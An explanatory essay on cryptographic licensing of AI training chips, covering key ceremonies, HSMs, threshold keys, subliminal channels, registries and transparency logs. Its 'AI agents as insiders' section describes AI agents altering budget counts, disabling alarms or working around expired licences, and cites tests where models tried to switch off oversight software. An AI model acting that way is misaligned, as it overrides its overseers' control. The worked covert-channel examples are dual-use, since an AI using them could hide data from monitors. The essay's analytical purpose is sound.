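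The internal witness records every departure from the script. IANA then publishes almost everything from the ceremony. The archive for *Root KSK Ceremony 41* (IANA, 2020) includes the script with the handwritten notes, film from three cameras, the logs, and a copy of the operating system that ran on the signing computer. IANA normally holds a ceremony every quarter, at least 33 days before the signatures are needed, which leaves time to repeat a failed ceremony. The sixty-second ceremony took place in August 2026 (IANA, *Root KSK Ceremony 62*, 2026).

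When travel stopped in early 2020, the volunteers ICANN had chosen from around the world to reduce risk could not reach its key signing ceremony. ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* explains that it held the ceremony in April with seven people on site and the volunteers taking part online. It also had the HSM sign nine months of material instead of three, so that nobody would have to meet again that year. Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* (2020) reports that ICANN moved the event from Virginia to California, and that four volunteers sent their safe-deposit keys to staff members who stood in for them. The last resort in ICANN's *Contingency Plans for Key Signing Key Ceremony* was to stop signing the root.

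ICANN's staff therefore had enough credentials that day to activate the HSM without any outsider in the room. In the dns-operations mailing list thread *Contingency plans for the next Root KSK Ceremony*, one of the organisers told critics that trust should not depend on the volunteers alone, because the cameras, logs and physical controls overlap. That is a fair answer for the DNS, whose users mostly want ICANN to succeed, but rival states could not accept it because they would have to lend their credentials to officials of whichever country had the building. They could copy the other precaution and sign further ahead, with the root key certifying the issuing keys for nine months at a time, but this would make it harder to withdraw that authority if one of the signatories changed its mind.

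### What rivals would dispute

A film of the ceremony shows who touched the HSM but not what happened inside it, which is where hostile governments would look for problems.

Saboteurs would probably start with the random number generator. A 256-bit key should be one of about 10^77 possibilities. Suppose a flaw known only to the saboteurs leaves 2^40 possibilities, about a trillion. The key would look normal, but at a billion guesses per second they could try every candidate in under twenty minutes. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the NSA deliberately weakened two American standards, the DES cipher and a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG. As a partial remedy, every state could bring its own random number and the HSM could combine them all. The result is random and secret if at least one of the numbers is, provided that the HSM actually combines them.

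Both countries would still have to trust the maker of the HSM. ICANN's *2024 Hardware Security Module Replacement* (2024) lists what ICANN wanted in a new device, including a display that shows witnesses what the machine is doing, usage logs, and a manufacturer with a solid reputation. ICANN chose a model from the French company Thales and was willing to generate a key on it while its security certification was still pending, partly because of Thales's reputation. China and the United States would be unlikely to agree on a list of reputable HSM makers, and neither could tell from the display whether the device was also storing the key somewhere else.

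Software is easier to check. IANA publishes its operating system with a hash, so anyone can examine the code and confirm that the published copy is unchanged. A sceptic would still want to inspect the computer in the room and watch somebody load that same copy onto it.

Hidden copies of a key may be impossible to rule out. Witnesses can count the backups that the script calls for, but no test proves that there isn't another. An HSM that does not allow its key to be exported reduces the danger, but it ties the key to one supplier. When the maker of ICANN's old HSMs stopped producing them, ICANN could not transfer the root key to another company's device and had to make a new key. Having to do this would be a much more serious problem for a key whose public half is wired into 100,000 accelerators. The signatories have to decide before the ceremony whether they are more worried about copies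 or about depending on one supplier.

### A key that nobody has seen

Many of these disputes disappear if no single machine ever has the whole key. In the earlier example of three-of-five signing, the private key x was the value of a curve f at zero, and each signatory had one point on the curve. But somebody had to choose the curve, and that person knew x. *Distributed key generation* makes the choice collective. Each signatory i chooses its own curve,

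fᵢ(z) = xᵢ + aᵢz + bᵢz²

using three random numbers, and privately sends every other signatory j the value fᵢ(j). Signatory j adds up the four values it receives and the one it calculated for itself:

f(j) = f₁(j) + f₂(j) + f₃(j) + f₄(j) + f₅(j)

The sum of five such curves is another curve of the same kind, so the totals are shares of a private key x = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅, which nobody has calculated. Any three signatories can use their shares to sign.

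They also need the public key. On an elliptic curve it is easy to multiply a fixed point G by a secret number, and it is supposed to be impractical to work backwards. Each signatory publishes xᵢG, and the sum of the five is xG, the group's public key. Each also publishes aᵢG and bᵢG, which lets signatory j check the value it received:

fᵢ(j)G = xᵢG + j(aᵢG) + j²(bᵢG)

If the two sides differ, j complains publicly, and the sender must produce a correct value or leave the group. A signatory that waited to see everyone else's points could choose its own point to cancel them out and take control of the key. Protocols prevent this by requiring all five signatories to publish hashes of their points before anyone reveals a point, and by requiring each to prove that it knows the secret number behind its point.

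Each state can now use its own HSM, software and random numbers in its own capital, so nobody has to travel. Bad random numbers in four capitals would not reveal x if those in the fifth were good and the messages between the capitals stayed private. A compromised HSM would leak one share, and a thief needs three.

Distributed key generation cannot stop three signatories from secretly pooling their shares and calculating the private key x, after which one official could sign alone. As with other threshold signatures, the licence would not show which states were responsible, so distributed generation is mainly useful where the chip has room for only one public key.

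### Hidden messages in signed data

Governments first faced this kind of mutual suspicion in arms control. A treaty banning all nuclear tests would need instruments, such as seismometers, on the territory of each country that might cheat. The monitoring country would worry that its host was altering the readings, while the host would worry that the instruments were also sending back other information. Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico, worked on systems that both countries could trust.

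If the instrument encrypted its reading together with an agreed pattern, the monitor could detect forgeries, because a made-up message would almost certainly decrypt without the pattern. With a pattern of 16 zeros, a random guess had a 1 in 65,536 chance of success. The host also had to be able to read the messages. With a single shared key, it could then forge them too, so it had to let each message out unread and receive the key afterwards. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) explained that public-key cryptography removed the need for this temporary trust. The host could hold the reading key in advance and inspect each message before it left, without being able to forge one.

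Simmons then found a flaw in his own field's solution. Suppose the instrument has two secret keys for encryption, and messages made with either key decrypt correctly with the host's key. The host sees the expected reading each time, but the monitor, which knows both secret keys, can also see which one the instrument used, so each message carries one extra bit. Simmons called this a *subliminal channel*.

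Digital signatures turned out to have far more room. In ElGamal's scheme, the ancestor of several modern ones, everyone knows a prime p and a base w. The signer has a private key x, and the public key is w^x mod p. To sign a message m, the signer picks a random r, computes R = w^r mod p, and finds the s that satisfies

m = xR + rs (mod p − 1)

The signature is the pair (R, s). A dishonest signer can choose r to be a secret message. Anyone who knows x can rearrange the equation and recover it:

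r = (m − xR)/s (mod p − 1)

In the treaty case the monitor built the instrument, so it may well know x.

As an example with small numbers, let p = 23, w = 5 and x = 9, which makes the public key 11. Suppose the instrument has to report a reading of 12 and smuggle out the number 7. It sets r = 7, which gives R = 17 and s = 5. The host checks the signature (17, 5) on the reading 12 and finds it valid. The monitor calculates (12 − 9 × 17)/5 modulo 22 and gets 7. The host has no reason to complain, because an honest instrument could have produced the same signature by chance.

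The problem had already come up with missiles. According to *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998), the United States considered a way in 1978 for the Soviet Union to count the missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos were occupied. In Klaus Schmeh's account (*Revisited*, ScienceBlogs, 2018), the Americans would keep moving 100 missiles among the silos, and a sealed unit in each silo would report "missile" or "no missile" with a checksum from a Soviet-built module. Simmons realised that the module could hide the silo's identity in its answer, because ten bits are enough to number 1,000 silos.

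Schmeh reports that the NSA thought the trick would be easy to prevent in practice and that, according to Simmons, the plan was dropped because of its cost. Schmeh could not work out from Simmons's published history how the original attack worked, and one of Schmeh's readers doubts whether Simmons named the right missile. The mathematics of the later signature schemes does not depend on that story.

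Simmons solved the trust problem in *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (1988). He linked two or more authentication systems so that each party had to trust only the part it had contributed. Data could be forged undetected only if all the parties worked together, and none of the data had to be kept secret from anyone. An accelerator could use the same idea by signing each report with two device keys, one from each of two rival blocs.

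### What leaves the data centre

In a licensing scheme, the developer's country is the host and the other signatories are the monitor. *Eliminating Broadband Covert Channels in DSA-Like Signatures* puts the capacity of the larger hidden channels in this family of signatures at about 256 bits per signature. If each of the 100,000 accelerators sends one signed attestation a day, 3.2 megabytes could leak daily, or 370 megabytes over the 116-day run. That is enough to leak the code that trains a frontier model, but not the model's weights.

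Nonces could leak more data. In Petrie's off-switch design, every security block on the chip sends out a 128-bit nonce with each licence request, and in one calculation he assumes 1,000 blocks per chip and two licences a day. The example cluster would then send out 3.2 gigabytes of nonces a day and 370 gigabytes over the run, enough for a model with 370 billion parameters at one byte each. A fragment of encrypted data looks the same as a random nonce. Only a dishonestly built block would send such fragments, and blocks this small should be relatively easy to audit. But Petrie lists secret exfiltration among the abuses his design must prevent, and acknowledges that random number generators are difficult to verify.

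One of his alternative blocks has no random number generator. It makes each nonce from a permanent identity number and a counter that rises with every licence. The developer can predict the next nonce and block anything else, so the nonce can't carry a hidden message. Five years of daily licences would take about 2,000 antifuses, which are tiny switches that a chip can set but never reset. However, predictable nonces would let a thief with an hour's access to the signatories' HSMs sign licences for years of future counter values. With random nonces, the thief could answer only the requests that chips had already made.

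The safest signature scheme is one in which each message has exactly one valid signature, because the signer then has nothing to choose. *Subversion-Resilient Signatures* (Ateniese, Magri and Venturi, 2015) proves that such schemes resist tampering with the signing software as long as the altered software still produces valid signatures. It also shows that a broad class of randomised schemes is vulnerable, even if each signature uses only one random bit. With these schemes, altered software can leak the private key over many signatures, and even an owner who knows the key cannot detect the leak. This matters to the signatories as much as to the developer, because an HSM running such software could publish a state's private key, a little at a time, in the licences it signs.

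Common elliptic-curve signatures fail this test. Petrie's main design uses ECDSA, the elliptic-curve version of the US government's DSA. In a paper circulated on the Cypherpunks mailing list (1993), Simmons called DSA the most hospitable setting for hidden messages found so far. The newer EdDSA scheme requires the signer to calculate r from the key and the message by a fixed formula, but outsiders cannot check that the signer did so. Hartl (2018), in *Subliminal Channels in High-Speed Signatures*, examined several ways to close the channel in EdDSA and concluded that none was viable in practice.

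Some forms of RSA and the BLS scheme have unique signatures, but a large quantum computer could break both. ML-DSA, NIST's main quantum-resistant signature standard, allows many valid signatures for each message. To get quantum resistance, the signatories may therefore have to accept a hidden channel and limit it by other means. Ateniese and colleagues describe a "reverse firewall", a device that replaces each outgoing signature with another valid one without knowing the private key. It works only for schemes that allow such a replacement, and it has to shut down permanently if it receives an invalid signature. A simpler precaution is to check the attestations inside the data centre, on equipment that both sides have inspected, and send out one total for the whole cluster.

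### Putting the public key into silicon

The factory can build the public key into the chip's mask ROM or write it into antifuses after making the chip. A chip's circuits are printed through a set of patterned plates called masks, and *mask ROM* is permanent memory whose contents are part of the pattern. Petrie prefers mask ROM because it leaves less opportunity for someone to write the wrong key, by accident or on purpose. Every chip from the same masks also has the same key, which makes inspection easier. Antifuses would let the signatories choose the key later and give each batch a different one. With mask ROM, each different key would need its own version of at least one mask.

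Somebody has to check that the masks match the design the signatories approved. The signatories can examine the layout file and compare its hash with that of the file the factory receives, but the factory could still make different masks. Aarne and Petrie therefore propose that each major bloc have an inspector on site, and that the machines might refuse to make any design except the approved one without an inspector's authorisation. A different organisation would test the chips, and buyers would receive a random mixture so that nobody could arrange to collect a doctored batch. These proposals were for the guarantee processor that would supervise an AI chip, but they would suit a chip with a built-in licence check just as well.

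They would also take about one finished device in every 1,000 for extensive testing. The most detailed test, imaging the circuits layer by layer, is expensive and might cover only some of the sample. If inspectors image a fraction q of the chips at random and n chips are faulty, the probability that they image at least one faulty chip is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

| Altered accelerators | Time they would need for 10^27 FLOP | Chance of imaging one at 1 in 1,000 | Chance at 1 in 10,000 |
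|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 317 years | 9.5% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 32 years | 63% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 3.2 years | 99.995% | 63% |
| 100,000 | 116 days | Almost certain | 99.995% |

Sampling works well against a forbidden training run, because a cheat needs tens of thousands of altered chips to finish in a useful time. It works badly against theft of a trained model, which Aarne and Petrie think may take only one compromised device. The figures also depend on the cheat being unable to influence which chips the inspectors take, and on the inspectors being able to recognise an altered circuit.

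Factories also install wrong keys by mistake. Most personal computers have Secure Boot, whose master key is called the Platform Key. American Megatrends (AMI), a firmware supplier, gave computer makers test keys that they should have replaced before selling their products. In July 2024 the security company Binarly announced that hundreds of products had gone on sale with AMI test keys, a failure it named PKfail. According to Binarly's *PKFail* (2024), the private half of one of these keys had leaked, which affected millions of devices. Anyone who had it could bypass Secure Boot on them.

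Binarly's researchers noticed a key labelled "DO NOT TRUST - AMI Test PK" while working on a new feature for their own product (Binarly, 2025). They date the key's leak to 2023, while TechSpot's *PKfail security flaw far more extensive than initially* dates it to 2022. In a later conference talk, LABScon's *PKfail* (2024), the researchers reported test keys in cash machines, payment terminals and voting machines, as well as 61 firmware files containing a non-production key from another supplier, Insyde.

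Following NIST's rule against letting test keys into service would have prevented all this, but apparently nobody at the companies compared the key in the finished product with the one that belonged there. This check would be cheap for a licensing scheme. Each signatory could buy a few accelerators, read out the public key, compare it with the fingerprint from the ceremony, and confirm that the chips reject a licence signed with the test key. These tests would not find a second, secret key that the chip also accepts, so the inspectors also need to image the circuits. A mistake would be harder to repair than PKfail. A computer maker can replace a Platform Key with an update, but Binarly notes that a related Intel feature has a key hash fused into the hardware, which can't easily be changed, and a key in mask ROM can't be changed at all.

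### Device keys and the registry

Unlike the root public key, a device key is different in each chip and has to stay secret. A manufacturer can let the chip create the key, either with a random number generator or from tiny physical differences between chips. The private half then never has to leave the chip. Alternatively, factory equipment can generate the key and write it into fuses, which is simpler to test but would let the factory keep a copy.

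In either case the chip gives its public key to the manufacturer, which signs a certificate stating that the key belongs to a genuine accelerator of a certain model, and keeps the list of certificates. When an accelerator later signs an attestation, the signatories follow the chain from the device key to the manufacturer's root key.

Other states have good reason to object to this arrangement. A chipmaker, perhaps on its government's orders, could certify keys for accelerators that do not exist. An ordinary computer with such a key could then pose as an idle accelerator in a warehouse while a real accelerator trained a model. The chipmaker could also withdraw the certificates of a foreign customer's chips, and signatories who relied on its list would then refuse to license those chips. Because the chipmaker knows which customer bought each chip, its registry would also give its government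 a fairly complete record of everyone else's computing power.

The signatories could keep their own registry. Each state could sign the list of public keys from every batch while its inspectors were at the factory, and a device key would be accepted only if enough states had signed the list containing it. Inspectors could then compare the number of certificates with the number of chips. Aarne and Petrie already recommend a registry of chips and owners, so that inspectors can visit at random and confirm that the owner still has each device. They also recommend sending failed devices to a trusted facility for destruction, which would stop anyone from reporting a working chip as scrap.

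For countries that cannot agree on a manufacturer, Aarne and Petrie suggest putting two guarantee processors in each device, one from each bloc. The device would lock if their outputs differed. This resembles Simmons's solution for treaty data. Countries outside the blocs could trust the device unless the blocs colluded. Aarne and Petrie imagine that the security hardware might then add 10% to costs instead of 5%. The processors would still need an enclosure that both blocs trusted, possibly one box inside another.

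Petrie also describes security blocks that share a secret key with the authoriser, as a precaution against quantum computers. These would make the registry far more sensitive, because anyone who copied its list of keys could approve licences for those blocks. With 1,000 blocks in each of 100,000 accelerators and a 256-bit key in every block, the list would take up 3.2 gigabytes. If five states each held a copy, each could approve licences alone.

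All of this assumes that a device key stays in its chip. In 2025 academic researchers showed that people with physical access to a server could extract attestation keys from widely used commercial processors. CNAS had warned of this weakness a year earlier, and under a licensing scheme the developer could exploit it. Someone with an extracted key can produce a valid signature for any report on any computer, so an attestation is then evidence that somebody has the key, but only weak evidence of what the chip is doing.

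The licence check is less vulnerable to stolen device keys. It relies only on a public key, so device keys do not help a developer forge a licence. Stolen keys could still help the developer obtain a licence dishonestly, by sending a request from an unapproved accelerator under the name of an approved one. Petrie's counter-based nonces would make this harder, because each nonce includes the identity number of the block that made it, which the signatories could check against their registry.

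Attestations of how much computing a chip has done need more protection. Petrie and Aarne propose an enclosure that permanently disables the accelerator before an intruder can reach its keys. Until such enclosures exist, the signatories would have to support attestations with evidence that does not depend on a device key. Aarne and Petrie suggest random inspections and tamper-resistant cameras. They would also have each device log when its power goes off and require the owner to explain the gaps. The signatories could rely on that log only if inspectors found the device intact.

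## Storing the signing keys and controlling their use

Accelerators can check licences without holding any secret, so the secrets that matter most are the signatories' private keys. Each signatory has to stop outsiders from copying its key or using it in place. An HSM protects well against copying, but its protection against unauthorised use depends on how strictly the people in charge of it choose to restrict use of the key.

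### What an HSM protects against

A hardware security module (HSM) never releases its private key, so hackers who take over the computers around it can't copy the key. If someone steals a good HSM, it should erase the key before they can extract it.

The usual measure of an HSM's quality is FIPS 140-3, the current version of the US standard. NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019) sets four levels of security, and a one-page summary by the testing company atsec (2019) lists what each level requires, including the following:

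| Level | Physical protection | Operators | Keys entered by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-grade parts | Separate roles, with no proof of identity | May be unencrypted |
| 2 | An opaque cover that shows signs of tampering | Must prove their role or identity | May be unencrypted |
| 3 | A strong case that reacts if someone opens a cover or door | Must each prove their own identity | Encrypted, through a trusted channel, or in separate parts |
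| 4 | A complete envelope that reacts to tampering, plus defences against abnormal conditions and induced faults | Must prove their identity in more than one way | As for Level 3 |

The usual reaction is to erase the keys. When a key is entered in separate parts, several people each type in one part, so none of them learns the whole key.

Few devices are rated Level 4, which seems the obvious choice for a root key that controls 100,000 accelerators. In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne counted four, from IBM and a company called Private Machines. Neither company has published much about its defences, because hardware makers often rely partly on secrecy. By then nobody had publicly broken any of the four, though an older IBM model had been broken. Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably defeat even the best enclosures now available.

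Certificates also expire. A 2020 version of NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* page gives newly validated devices five years on the active list, and gives 21 September 2026 as the date for retiring all remaining certificates under the previous standard, FIPS 140-2. NIST's *Certificate #4558*, for a Level 4 IBM module, expires on that date. Expiry does not itself make an HSM weaker, but NIST tells agencies not to choose products from the retired list. A treaty that required current certificates could therefore force a signatory to move its root key to new hardware partway through the key's life.

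A more basic limitation is that NIST wrote the standard for sensitive but unclassified information. Its examples of attackers are hackers, political activists and economic competitors, and it aims mainly to make an attack cost more than the attacker could gain. By contrast, the main attacker in Petrie's off-switch paper is a secret project with a billion dollars, and the more ambitious one is a state. NIST warns that meeting the standard does not make a device secure and leaves the operator to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, so a signatory that accepted too much risk would also expose the other four to it.

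Rival states may be able to adopt the standard's requirements despite its American origin. According to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Standards*, the detailed requirements are in an international standard, ISO/IEC 19790, and independent laboratories do the testing before a joint US and Canadian programme reviews the results. atsec notes that each approval authority can adapt the annexes, which include the list of permitted algorithms. Rival states could therefore use their own laboratories, but each would have to decide how far to trust the others' test reports.

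### Backups and operator quorums

Petrie warns that an attacker could destroy the signing keys or steal them. If an attacker destroyed every copy of a key, the chips that depended on it would never run again, so he recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places far apart. If an attacker stole the key, they could unlock those chips, and each backup is another copy that could be stolen. Tamper protection increases the need for backups, because a hardware security module (HSM) that erases its key when it detects an intruder may also erase it after a false alarm.

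Operator quorums ease this conflict. The signatory encrypts each backup and requires several smart cards to decrypt it, so a burglar who takes only the backup cannot read it. It can also require several cards for signing, as ICANN does by requiring cards from three of its seven crypto officers. If all five signatories followed ICANN's rule and a licence needed three national signatures, outsiders would have to corrupt at least nine people in three countries and reach an HSM or a backup in each country.

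A government that wants to misuse its own key has a much easier task, because it can order its officers to insert their cards and replace any who refuse.

### When the lawful owner signs

An HSM can check that the right people have requested a signature, but not whether they should have requested it. If a government orders its regulator to license a forbidden run, the officers enter the room, prove who they are and sign, and an auditor who looks at the HSM's records will find that everyone followed the procedure.

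A company that holds a key can face the same pressure. In February 2016 a US court ordered Apple to help the FBI get into a dead attacker's iPhone by writing special software, which the phone would run only with Apple's signature. Apple fought the order in public, and the FBI dropped the case after finding another way in. The order did not require Apple to hand over its signing key, because a signature would have been enough. A chipmaker that received a similar secret order might not be able to tell the other signatories.

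Engineers can build some limits into the equipment. A signatory could program its HSM to refuse any licence above a certain size, but this works only if the owner cannot change the program or load the key into another device. Chandra and colleagues' scheme for governing AI agents gives the chip a ceiling that no licence can exceed, whoever signs it. Each accelerator's share of the example run is 10^22 FLOP. A ceiling at that level would prevent a single licence from letting a chip run for years, but a signatory under pressure could still license another 100,000 chips.

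Requiring several states to sign each licence gives better protection, because a government can compel its own officers more easily than another country's. This protection fails if the keyholders are independent only on paper, as they were for the US government's Clipper chip, whose keys were split between two agencies of the same executive branch.

In 1993 the US government proposed the Clipper chip, an encryption chip for telephones designed by the NSA. Each chip had its own secret key, and the government would keep a copy so that investigators with legal authority could listen to calls. To reassure the public, it planned to split each copy into two parts and give one to NIST and the other to the Treasury Department. Neither part was any use alone, so a thief would have had to steal both. But both agencies belonged to the executive branch, so the split gave people little protection against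 the government itself. Five signatories would have the same problem if three of them took orders from the same government.

Users could also defeat the Clipper chip without touching the stored keys, however carefully the two agencies guarded their halves. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could keep the encryption while making the government's copy of the key useless, because the chip relied on a check of only 16 bits. The government later abandoned the plan.

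Supporters of controls in AI chips still want to avoid repeating Clipper. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) contrasts Clipper's "built-in back door" with the security module in Apple's phones, and argues that well-designed controls need no secret monitoring. The distinction is fair on privacy, because someone with a stolen licence key could not use it to read a developer's data. But a foreign government may consider licence keys worse than a back door, because whoever holds them could stop the country's largest data centres, while the Clipper agencies could not switch off anyone's telephone.

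### How many signatures a training run needs

The root key could stay in a safe if its holders used it only a few times a year. How often they must use it depends on how often the chips request licences.

With Petrie's figures of 1,000 security blocks per chip and two licences per block each day, the example cluster needs

100,000 chips × 1,000 blocks × 2 = 200 million licences a day,

or about 2,300 a second. Petrie's own example has a million chips, which would need 3.65 trillion licences over five years. (He gives 36 trillion, ten times too many, but the error does not weaken his argument, which is that two random nonces will almost never match.)

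After a power cut, the signing service would need to work much faster than the average rate. Each licence adds to a block's allowance, which is the number of operations the block may still authorise. Every block starts with an allowance of zero when the chip powers on, so the whole cluster would need 100 million licences before it could resume work. A service that could sign only 2,300 a second would take twelve hours to issue them, and the run would lose 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP. To restart the cluster in ten minutes, the service would have to sign about 167,000 licences a second.

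Three months of licences for this one cluster would need about 18 billion signatures, more than any key ceremony could produce. The officers couldn't sign the licences in advance either, because each one has to include a random nonce that the block has not yet generated. The root key can therefore only certify an issuing key, which has to sign licences automatically in an HSM with a permanent connection to the outside world. The issuing key makes nearly all the signatures and is far easier to attack than the root key, which is protected by safes, cameras and witnesses.

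The issuing key can also undermine the approval rule. If the five signatory states jointly certify one issuing key and let a single organisation run it, three-of-five approval applies only when they sign the certificate, and that organisation can then license whatever it likes until the key expires. To keep the rule in force, each state needs its own issuing key, and the blocks must check that every licence has three signatures. The five states would together have to make 600 million signatures a day.

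### Signing in batches

Petrie does not suggest it, but the signatories could avoid most of this work by signing licences in batches. The method uses a *hash tree*, which combines many messages into one short fingerprint:

1. A computer collects the nonces from all 100 million blocks and calculates the hash of each one.
2. It joins the hashes in pairs and calculates the hash of each pair, then does the same with the results, until one hash remains. For 100 million nonces this takes 27 rounds.
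3. The signatories sign the final hash.
4. Each block receives the signatures and the 27 hashes that connect its own nonce to the final one. It repeats the 27 calculations and checks that it arrives at the hash the signatories signed.

Nobody can add a nonce afterwards without changing the final hash. The cluster would need two batches a day, and with three signatories approving each batch, that means six signatures a day instead of 600 million. After a power cut, one batch could restart the whole cluster. Each signatory would sign only twice a day, so people could approve each signature in person, and the key would not need a permanent connection.

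This approach would make the security block more complicated, because it would need a circuit for calculating hashes and about 860 bytes of extra data for each licence. Chips that restart between batches would have to wait for the next one or get licences from a small online service. The HSM in that service could limit it to licensing a few thousand chips a day, too few to train a frontier model.

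Batches also make it harder to see what a signature covers. If the developer sends the signatories only the final hash, that hash could cover nonces from a second, hidden cluster. If the developer sends the full list, about 1.6 gigabytes per batch, the signatories can count the nonces. However, the list could also carry stolen data, as calculated earlier. The best solution may be for inspectors to build the tree inside the data centre, on equipment that both sides have examined, and send out only the final hash.

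Petrie describes counter-based nonces as an alternative, and these would let the signatories sign licences in advance, because everyone would know the next nonce. Petrie and Aarne suggest delivering licences through a data diode, a link that carries data in only one direction, which would work if no random nonce had to leave the building. A month's licences for the cluster would require 6 billion signatures, which would take up about 384 gigabytes without batching. The signatories would have to guard these stored licences as carefully as a key, because anyone who copied them could run the cluster for a month.

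### Slow approval and fast enforcement

People cannot review a training run in depth twice a day, no matter how few signatures are required. Chandra and colleagues handle a similar problem for deployed AI agents by separating a slow process from a fast one. In the slow process, people decide once per period whether an agent may run, and a signed licence records the model, computing budget, start and end dates, and any conditions. In the fast process, the chip subtracts each piece of work from the budget and stops when nothing is left. The chip does not need to contact the decision-makers while it is working, so a slow vote or a broken connection does not interrupt it.

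Training licences could use the same division. The five signatories might meet once a month to approve 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 30 days of work for the example cluster. The issuing keys would then release the budget in half-day portions without another meeting. Petrie's design needs this middle step because a power loss erases the allowance held in his blocks.

The division also shows which decisions a machine can make. Chandra and colleagues point out that a chip can attest to facts, such as which model ran and how much computing it used, but not to whether the result was harmful. An issuing service can automatically check that a request comes from a registered chip and fits the remaining budget. If someone reports that the half-trained model has a dangerous ability, people must decide what to do and be able to stop the service before it releases the next portion.

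### A public record of licences

Several signatories could still agree to license a run in secret, or the operator of an issuing key could do so alone. The web had a similar problem because browsers trust many certificate authorities, any of which could issue a certificate for a bank's website without the bank knowing.

The remedy was Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs. A certificate authority submits each new certificate to several logs and receives a signed receipt from each. Major browsers reject a certificate without enough receipts, so an authority has to disclose a certificate for it to be useful. Each log is a hash tree to which its operator can add entries. If the operator removes or changes an old entry, the final hash no longer matches the earlier ones, and anyone who has kept the earlier hashes can prove it. Banks and other site owners can search the logs for certificates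 in their names, which makes it likely that somebody will notice a false certificate, although the logs do not prevent an authority from issuing one.

An accelerator could likewise refuse any licence without log receipts. With batches, the example run would add only 232 entries in 116 days. The log would also make it easier to show that a state did *not* sign something. Petrie and Aarne think this requires evidence from every device. Without a log, that evidence would have to cover each backup too, and a suspicious rival could always claim that there was another copy. If chips accept only logged licences, the rival needs to know only what is in the log, because an unlogged signature will not start a chip.

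Log receipts are reliable only if the log operators are honest, and the operators face the same pressures as the signatories. An operator could issue a receipt and never publish the entry. On the web, others can check for this by comparing what different users have seen, but an accelerator without a network connection can't check whether the entry was published.

If each of the five signatories runs one log and a licence needs receipts from three of them, any three states that could approve a secret run could also supply its receipts. Requiring four receipts would guarantee that at least one came from a state outside that group, but any two states could then block every run by withholding receipts. The signatories would do better to include logs run by countries or institutions that hold no signing key. Logs are most useful against the operator of a single issuing key, who would need help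 from several independent log operators to hide anything.

Developers and governments will also object to publishing the licences. An entry could reveal who is training a model, when the run began and how large it is, which competitors would pay to know. A government training a military model may not want to admit that the project exists. Petrie and Aarne discuss the same conflict over detailed records of what chips have done, and suggest two compromises. The developer could keep the records sealed, like an aircraft's black box, unless there is an incident, or regulators could receive them after a delay, once the secrets are less valuable.

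Licences could be recorded in a public log. Each entry would contain only a hash of the licence mixed with a random number, so the entry would reveal nothing about the licence's contents. The developer would have to show the licence itself to the other signatories after, say, six months. During a visit, an inspector could choose an accelerator at random, ask for its latest licence and check that the hash is in the log. Outsiders would still see that somebody had received a licence, unless developers also submitted meaningless entries on days they were not training.

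With this delay, the 116-day run would end about two months before the other signatories could read its first licence. If the run broke the agreement, they would find out too late to stop it. The prospect of being caught afterwards may deter a company that has to keep doing business with its regulator, but a state that expects a decisive advantage from the model would probably accept it. The signatories should therefore be able to read the entries at once, even if the public has to wait.

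### AI agents as insiders

Developers can reasonably argue for running the issuing service themselves, because a broken connection to an outside service could cut chips off from their licences. Petrie warns of this risk and suggests making licences last for days, or delivering them by satellite or on storage devices carried to the site. An HSM inside the data centre would avoid the problem. The signatories would approve a monthly budget, and the HSM would release it in portions even if every outside line were down.

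The developer's employees and AI agents could then misuse the service. An agent that maintains the computers around the HSM could do so without extracting the key, by sending the HSM requests that look routine, altering the count of the remaining budget, or turning off an alarm. It might do this even if its goal isn't to train a forbidden model. For example, an agent instructed to keep a run going might treat an expired licence as another fault to work around.

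In staged tests, AI models have tried to switch off software meant to oversee them. A licensing service would have to withstand similar attempts, and its usual safeguards were designed for people. Operator quorums work because it is difficult to corrupt, say, three people at once. Three copies of one model may all make the same mistake or respond to the same message, so they should count as one operator at most. Multi-factor authentication, which FIPS 140-3 requires at Level 4, helps little if an agent can read both the password and the one-time code. An agent would find it harder to imitate a person who has to insert a card and press a button on the HSM, though it may still mislead that person about what the signature is for.

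The signatories could let agents handle routine renewals and require people from outside the company to handle anything that raises the budget, adds chips or changes the monitoring. The HSM should keep its own count of the FLOP it has released and send its records directly to the signatories over a line that the developer's systems cannot alter. Batch signing would let the signatories keep the issuing keys out of the data centre. The developer's agents would then handle only finished licences, which they could lose or delay but not change.

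## Replacing keys after the chips are sold

A web server's operator can replace its key in a few minutes. They generate a new key pair, get a certificate for the public key, switch the server over, and destroy the old private key once everything works. Visitors notice nothing, because their browsers trust the authority that signed the certificate and have never stored the server's own key.

Like a browser, a licensed accelerator stores the public key that it uses to check everything else, and it sits in somebody else's building. In Petrie's off-switch design, this key is part of the chip's wiring, so an owner cannot substitute another one. The signatories cannot replace it either, so rotation (planned replacement) is impossible and the key has to last as long as the chip.

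If a factory makes one model of accelerator for two years and each chip works for five, the signatories will need the same private key for seven years. That is longer than the one to three years NIST suggests for a signing key. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute, that a generation of accelerators stops being useful for frontier development 2.7 to 3.9 years after its launch. But older chips can still do harm. In its fifth year, the example cluster could still perform 10^27 FLOP in 116 days.

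Rotation would make theft much harder. If each of five keys has a 2% chance of being stolen in a year, as assumed earlier, thieves have a 0.76% chance of collecting three of them within five years. If all five signatories replace their keys every year and the chips reject the old ones, the chance falls to about 0.04%.

### Building a replacement into the chip

The simplest precaution is to give each signatory spare keys. Four 64-byte public keys for each of five signatories take up 10,240 bits. At roughly one transistor per bit of mask ROM, storing them would make Petrie's 40,000-transistor security block about a quarter larger. With 1,000 blocks on a chip, the extra circuitry would be only about 0.01% of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100.

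The spare keys are harder to manage outside the chip than inside it. Each signatory must generate all four private keys before production starts, then guard three of them for years before using them. Accepting all four from the start would only give thieves more keys to steal, so the chip needs some way to record which key is current.

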